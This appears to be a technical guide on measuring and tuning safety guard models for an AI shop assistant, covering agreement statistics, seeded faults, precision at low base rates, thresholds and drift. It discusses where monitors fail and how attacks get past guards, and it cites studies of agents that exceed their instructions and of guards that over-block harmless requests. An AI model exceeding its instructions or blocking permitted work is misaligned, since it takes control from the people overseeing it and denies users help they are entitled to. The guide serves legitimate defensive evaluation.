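Suppose two members of staff label the same 1,000 replies. Both reject 30, both accept 930, and each rejects 20 that the other accepts. They agree on 96% of the replies, but two people who each rejected 5% at random would agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e) = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.58

Here a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. Both people rejected only 30 of the 70 replies that at least one of them rejected.

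The same 96% agreement is much stronger evidence when half of the cases are bad. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), two annotators agreed on 96% of 200 cases, about half of them valid by design. If each annotator accepted about half, kappa was about 0.92. Measured against the final labels, the project's automatic verifier wrongly accepted two cases and wrongly rejected two. Both error rates were therefore about 2%, but with only about 100 cases of each kind, either true rate could be as high as 7%.

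Agreement is often lower when the labels require moral judgement. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), annotators rated agents' behaviour from 0 to 5, and their ratings scored 0.469 on a similar scale of agreement.

The head of customer service settles the disagreements, but the original labels are worth keeping because they show which rules people find hard to apply. They also show how small a difference between guards the test can detect. If two careful people disagree about 4% of replies, the shop will struggle to tell a guard with a 1% false-alarm rate from one with 2%.

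For *SafePyramid*, Zhang and colleagues removed the cases their reviewers found ambiguous. Removing them gives cleaner scores but makes the test easier than real traffic. The shop should keep ambiguous replies in the set, with "unclear" as the correct verdict until someone clarifies the rule.

### Seeding faults

Real traffic may contain few examples of the worst violations, so the shop also has to make some. It takes an output that staff have accepted, changes one thing so that it breaks one rule, and checks whether the checker's verdict changes. In "You have 30 days from delivery", it could change 30 to 40 or "delivery" to "purchase". In a refund request, it could replace the order number with another customer's. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) applies this method to agents that use medical records, and calls the original a clean parent and the altered copy a mutant.

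In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) applied the method to tools that detect made-up references in scientific papers. They altered real references in specific ways, and added some invented by language models and some found in published papers. Results varied widely by type of fault. GPT-5.1 caught every reference with a nonexistent venue or placeholder authors, but almost every model had trouble with swapped author lists and titles that differed from the real one by a word or two. An average over all the faults would mostly reflect how many easy ones the testers included.

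The checker has to judge the clean parents too, because one that rejects everything catches every seeded fault. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) warns about a milder form of this failure, in which a judge that lists many possible problems is more likely to name the seeded one, even when most of the others are invalid.

A checker can't catch a fault that doesn't change its input. If an assistant refunds the wrong order and then tells the customer, "Your refund is on its way", the checker needs the refund request and the order record as well as that message to catch the mistake.

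Seeded faults can also be unrealistic. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger found that made-up references occurring in practice usually had several defects, while the references they had altered themselves rarely did. The catch rate on seeded faults is therefore best for comparing two checkers or finding a weakness, and the random sample of real replies is better for estimating how many bad replies get through.

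The shop can also put faults in a validator's own code to see whether the validator's tests detect them. For example, a programmer changes "at most 30 days" to "at most 31" and runs the tests. If they all pass, none of them covers day 31. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) distinguishes this from seeding faults in the material the validator reads, which shows whether the validator detects bad outputs.

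### What a clean test proves

Suppose the guard catches all 300 forbidden replies in the test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If it misses a share m of such replies, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent examples is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − m)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which is m = 0.99%. So the shop can say with 95% confidence that the guard misses no more than about 1% of replies like those in the test. A quick approximation is 3/n, which gives 10% for 30 examples and 0.1% for 3,000. With one miss in 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

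The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate based on only 26 harmless texts. Even if none of them had raised a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 11%. Showing that a guard's false-alarm rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 harmless examples with no false alarms.

These limits assume that the examples are independent and resemble the replies the guard will check. Three hundred paraphrases of "we always make exceptions" test little more than one sentence would. Fixed test sets also overstate how well a guard will perform against people who adapt to it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a large drop in performance even on prompts that were new but not adapted to the guard.

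### When forbidden outputs are rare

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are forbidden. Its checker catches 95% of the forbidden ones and raises a false alarm on 0.05% of the rest. It therefore rejects 95 forbidden exchanges and about 500 permitted ones, so only about 16% of its rejections are correct despite the low false alarm rate.

If π is the share of exchanges that are forbidden (the base rate), c the share of those that the checker catches, and f its false-alarm rate, then the share of rejections that are correct, called the precision, is

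πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

Precision depends on the share of bad outputs in the traffic as well as on the checker. In the shop, 5% of replies are bad, so if a guard catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%, 83% of its rejections are correct. In the service with 100 forbidden exchanges per million, less than 1% of the same guard's rejections would be correct.

A balanced test set, with equal numbers of forbidden and permitted examples, hides this. The table compares two checkers that both catch 95%.

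| False-alarm rate | F1 on 1,000 forbidden and 1,000 permitted examples | False alarms per million exchanges | Precision with 100 forbidden per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.974 | 500 | 16% |
| 1% | 0.969 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

One checker raises 20 times as many false alarms as the other, but their F1 scores are almost the same because each raises at most about ten on a set with only 1,000 permitted examples. For the same reason, the shop can't use gpt-oss-safeguard's F1 scores of around 80% on public datasets to work out how many good replies the model would block.

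*StepShield* (2026) tested two monitors that look for agents exceeding their instructions. One, a language model, caught 95.4% of such runs and raised false alarms on 5.6% of acceptable runs. The other, which matches fixed patterns, caught 86% but raised false alarms on 78% of acceptable runs. When 8.1% of runs exceeded instructions, 60% of the first monitor's alerts were correct, compared with 9% of the second's.

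Low precision matters most when an alert accuses someone. ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, screened submissions for made-up references, rejected papers where it confirmed them, and reported a significant false-alarm rate. Kim and colleagues tested tools that detect such references and estimated their precision at a base rate of 2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise independent tool, caught fewer than half of the made-up references, and about 16% of its flags would be correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92%, but only about 10% of its flags would be correct. Kim and colleagues recommend treating a flag as a reason for a person to check the reference, not as a finding.

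### Choosing the threshold

To choose a threshold, the shop needs a score for each reply, but many guard models return only a word. *TWGuard* (2026) uses the probability that such a model assigns to the first token of its verdict as the score. If a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.3 and "safe" 0.7, its verdict is "safe", but a shop with a threshold of 0.2 for "unsafe" would block the reply.

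If the scores were accurate probabilities, the shop could calculate the threshold directly. Suppose a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M. Blocking a reply is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss exceeds that of a false alarm, that is, when the probability that the reply is bad is above F/(F + M). If F is $2 and M is $20, the threshold is about 9%. But scores often aren't accurate probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the lowest false-alarm rates on *HALLMARK*, yet its stated confidence was among the least reliable.

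Trying several thresholds on the labelled set is safer. The catch rates and false-alarm rates below are invented, and the daily figures are based on 1,000 replies, 50 of them bad.

| Block at a score of | Bad replies caught | False-alarm rate | Misses a day | False alarms a day | Daily cost if a miss costs $20 | Daily cost if a miss costs $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.2% | 20 | 1.9 | $404 | $104 |
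| 0.5 | 80% | 1% | 10 | 9.5 | $219 | $69 |
| 0.2 | 92% | 5% | 4 | 47.5 | $175 | $115 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 20% | 1 | 190 | $400 | $385 |

If a false alarm costs $2, the best of these thresholds is 0.2 when a miss costs $20 and 0.5 when a miss costs $5. The best threshold also depends on how often the generator produces bad replies. If the shop improves its assistant so that only five replies a day are bad, 0.5 becomes the best choice even at $20 a miss, because the stricter threshold would now catch fewer bad replies but still block just as many good ones.

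*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) shows that lowering a guard's blocking threshold can stop many more attacks but also block many more harmless tasks. Its guard assigns a level to each action. When one version blocked only at level 4, 19.6% of attacks succeeded and it blocked 3.6% of harmless tasks. When it blocked from level 2 upwards, 3.2% of attacks succeeded and it blocked 14.6% of harmless tasks.

Some misses are too serious to average with the rest, such as passing a reply that tells a customer a recalled battery is safe. For a rule meant to catch such replies, the shop should set the highest miss rate it will accept, then choose the threshold that gives the fewest false alarms without exceeding that rate.

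### Asking until an answer passes

A checker's precision also depends on how good the generator is. This matters a lot when the system keeps asking for new answers until one passes. Suppose the checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the generator is right with probability p, the share of accepted answers that are right is

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.10(1 − p)).

If the generator is right 60% of the time, the chance that a passing answer is right is 0.57/0.61, or 93%. If the generator is right 10% of the time, the chance is 0.095/0.185, or 51%. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't change the chance that a passing answer is right, because the number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula.

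When questions differ in difficulty, making more attempts lowers the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose the generator is right 60% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the other half. After one attempt per question, 84% of the accepted answers are right. If the system keeps trying until every question has an accepted answer, that share falls to 72%, because the extra answers come mostly from the hard questions.

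Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on short programming tasks. They used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to judge whether programs were correct. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For some models, even the accepted programs were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could match that accuracy. They then gave one point for a right program and deducted up to eight for a wrong one. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when they ignored the compute used, and for some weak models it was zero.

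Later research has tried to build better checkers and use imperfect ones more carefully. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines several weak checkers. It defines the generation-verification gap as the difference between how often at least one sampled answer is right and how often the system selects a right one. The gap can be large. In data reanalysed in Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a small Llama model eventually produced a right answer to 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but majority voting selected the right answer to only about 43%.

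Iyengar also found that combining checkers helps on some tasks and not others. On one set of mathematics problems, the answer with the highest combined score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for language models acting as judges. On a set of difficult science questions, this method did worse than asking one judge once, and was right about 43% of the time.

The seemingly conflicting findings of Iyengar and Stroebl and colleagues on whether stronger models are harder to check can both be true, because they measure different error rates. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the share of wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is the chance that a wrong program passes, while the earlier result concerned the chance that a passing program is wrong. Suppose every right program passes, and the strong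 model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%. Then, with the pass rates above, 97% of the strong model's accepted programs are right, compared with 88% of the weak one's, because the strong model writes so few wrong programs.

How strict a checker is should also depend on the number of attempts. Iyengar studied a checker for an agent's fixes to software problems. With one attempt per problem, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct fixes and there was no other attempt to use instead. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold helped. Iyengar's method chooses these settings from a small labelled sample, and in tests it came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight.

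More tests don't help much if they all rest on the same misunderstanding. In *Verification Trap* (2026), when the task description contained a false premise, having the checking model write 30 tests instead of 5 hardly reduced how often the system chose a wrong program.

### Unfamiliar policies, other languages and harmless requests

Published comparisons can narrow the choice of guard model, but the shop still needs its own test. A guard's score on simple rules doesn't reliably predict how it will handle complicated ones. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Grok 4.3 found exactly the right violations in 52.7% of cases when the rules were separate, compared with 41.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. On policies built from invented concepts, Grok's rate was 3.5% and Gemini's was 13.1%. Running the model inside a coding agent, which can work through a policy in stages, raised Claude Opus 4.7's exact matches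 on policies with exceptions from 33.3% to 41.1%.

Guards also tend to do worse outside English. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on conversations in English and ten African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Zulu. Each conversation came with a policy for the situation. The table gives F1 scores for some of the models.

| Model | Policy and conversation in English | Policy in English, conversation in an African language | Both in an African language |
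|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general model) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model lost almost 30 points when the policy was in the same African language as the conversation instead of English. A shop with customers in several countries might therefore do better to keep one English policy for this model, though DynaGuard did better with a translated one. The African-language texts are machine translations of conversations that language models wrote, so translation errors may explain part of the decline. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) suggests that some failures are specific to one prompt in one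 language, so testing a few prompts in each language isn't enough.

Over-blocking benchmarks contain harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Two common ones are XSTest and OR-Bench. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 22 of 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts, while one other detector rejected two and another rejected none. But those two detectors also let more attacks through, so their low counts don't make them better guards.

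These benchmarks are deliberately difficult, so they don't predict how much ordinary traffic a guard will block. *PGuard* (2026) reports that most versions of its guard blocked about 14% to 15% of the harmless requests in XSTest and OR-Bench, and the best version blocked about 6%. On harmless text from real users, the versions blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of requests and 2.3% to 2.8% of answers. Even at 2.3%, a guard would block about 22 good replies in the shop every day.

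Making a guard stricter on one kind of request can also make it block similar requests that are harmless. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that training its guard to catch more harmful requests written in disguised forms repeatedly caused it to block more harmless requests written in the same forms.

### Running silently, then blocking

Once the shop has a threshold, it runs the guard on live replies and records the verdicts without acting on them, as Anthropic did with Constitutional Classifiers++. It then compares the number of flags with the number expected from the labelled set. If the guard should catch 92% of bad replies and wrongly flag 5% of good ones, the shop expects about 94 flags a day. If it gets 250, either the assistant is worse than the shop thought or real replies differ from those in the labelled set. Reading a sample of the flags will usually show which.

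The silent run should last long enough to cover a full week and any unusual period the shop can foresee, such as a sale. It also shows the delay under real load. However, it can't show how customers will react to a block. Some will rephrase the question and try again, which gives the assistant another chance to make the same mistake.

The shop can then start blocking with the rules that have the fewest false alarms, on perhaps a tenth of conversations. It should decide beforehand what would make it switch the guard back to silent mode, such as twice the expected number of blocks in a day.

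### Reviewing disputed cases

When a guard model and a label disagree, the label may be wrong. A reviewer should judge the case against the rule before seeing either verdict, then compare that judgment with both.

| What the reviewer finds | Source of the error | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The rule settles the case, and the guard broke it | The checker | The guard's instructions, model or threshold |
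| The rule settles the case, and the label is wrong | The label | The label, and any measurement that used it |
| Careful readers can defend either verdict | An ambiguous specification | The wording, after the head of customer service decides |
| The rule gives a clear verdict that the shop doesn't want | A wrong specification | The rule itself |
| The guard applied the rule correctly to a wrong delivery date | The records | The data |

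A team that doesn't review its guard's apparent failures for labelling errors might spend weeks adjusting a guard that was following its policy correctly. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) examined 1,420 of its guard's apparent failures on English-language benchmarks and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were labelling errors, mostly harmless text labelled harmful. Only 3% of the apparent false alarms were labelling errors.

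The developers had an interest in finding the benchmark wrong. Reviewing only the failures also biases the result, because it can only raise the guard's score. If the guard's verdict matched a wrong label, the case counted as a success and nobody reviewed it. The shop should therefore also review a random sample of the cases where the guard's verdict matches the label.

The ranking of checkers sometimes depends on something the specification doesn't define. For example, existing tools differ on whether a real paper cited with the wrong venue counts as a made-up reference. When Kim and colleagues treated flags on such references as false accusations, their simple rule-based tool overtook the same tool combined with a language model. More testing could not have shown which was better until someone decided what the tools should catch.

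### Keeping the measurements current

To investigate a verdict later, the shop needs to know exactly what the guard saw. For each check, the log should record:

- the reply, the conversation and the records supplied to the guard
- the score, the threshold, the verdict and the rule cited
- the versions of the assistant, guard, instructions and policy
- what the software did next, and any later appeal, complaint or correction

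These logs contain customers' personal details, so the shop should also limit who can read them and delete them after a set time.

A customer who gets a fixed message instead of an answer needs an easy way to reach a person. Appeals reveal false alarms, but most customers won't appeal. If one in 20 wrongly blocked customers does, three successful appeals in a week suggest about 60 false alarms. Appeals hardly ever reveal misses, since a customer who has received an overgenerous promise has no reason to object until the shop refuses to honour it. The shop therefore has to keep checking a random sample of passed replies for as long as it uses the guard.

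The shop should test the guard again whenever it changes the assistant's model. Iyengar used 19 models that score answers to compare two generators. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 let through more of the stronger generator's wrong answers than of the weaker one's. The difference disappeared when Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed. A pass-or-fail test has no threshold to adjust, so a stronger generator may need better tests.

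The guard can change even when the shop does nothing. Kim and colleagues tested some models twice through an outside service, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of real references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. Rewording the instructions can have a larger effect. In their tests, it moved a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

New kinds of traffic can cause the same problem. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real references from 2021 to 2023 but 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, probably because it treated unfamiliar papers as fakes. A guard might make a similar mistake with a product the shop started selling last week.

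When the policy changes, the labels have to change first. Otherwise, a guard that correctly applies a longer refund window would appear to miss violations. Labels can also go out of date without a policy change, because people's criteria drift as they read more outputs.

Full tests take staff time, but a small automatic one can run every night. The shop could send the guard 50 seeded faults and the 50 clean originals they were made from, then compare the verdicts with the previous night's. A few changes may be random variation. If ten verdicts change, someone should investigate before the shop opens.
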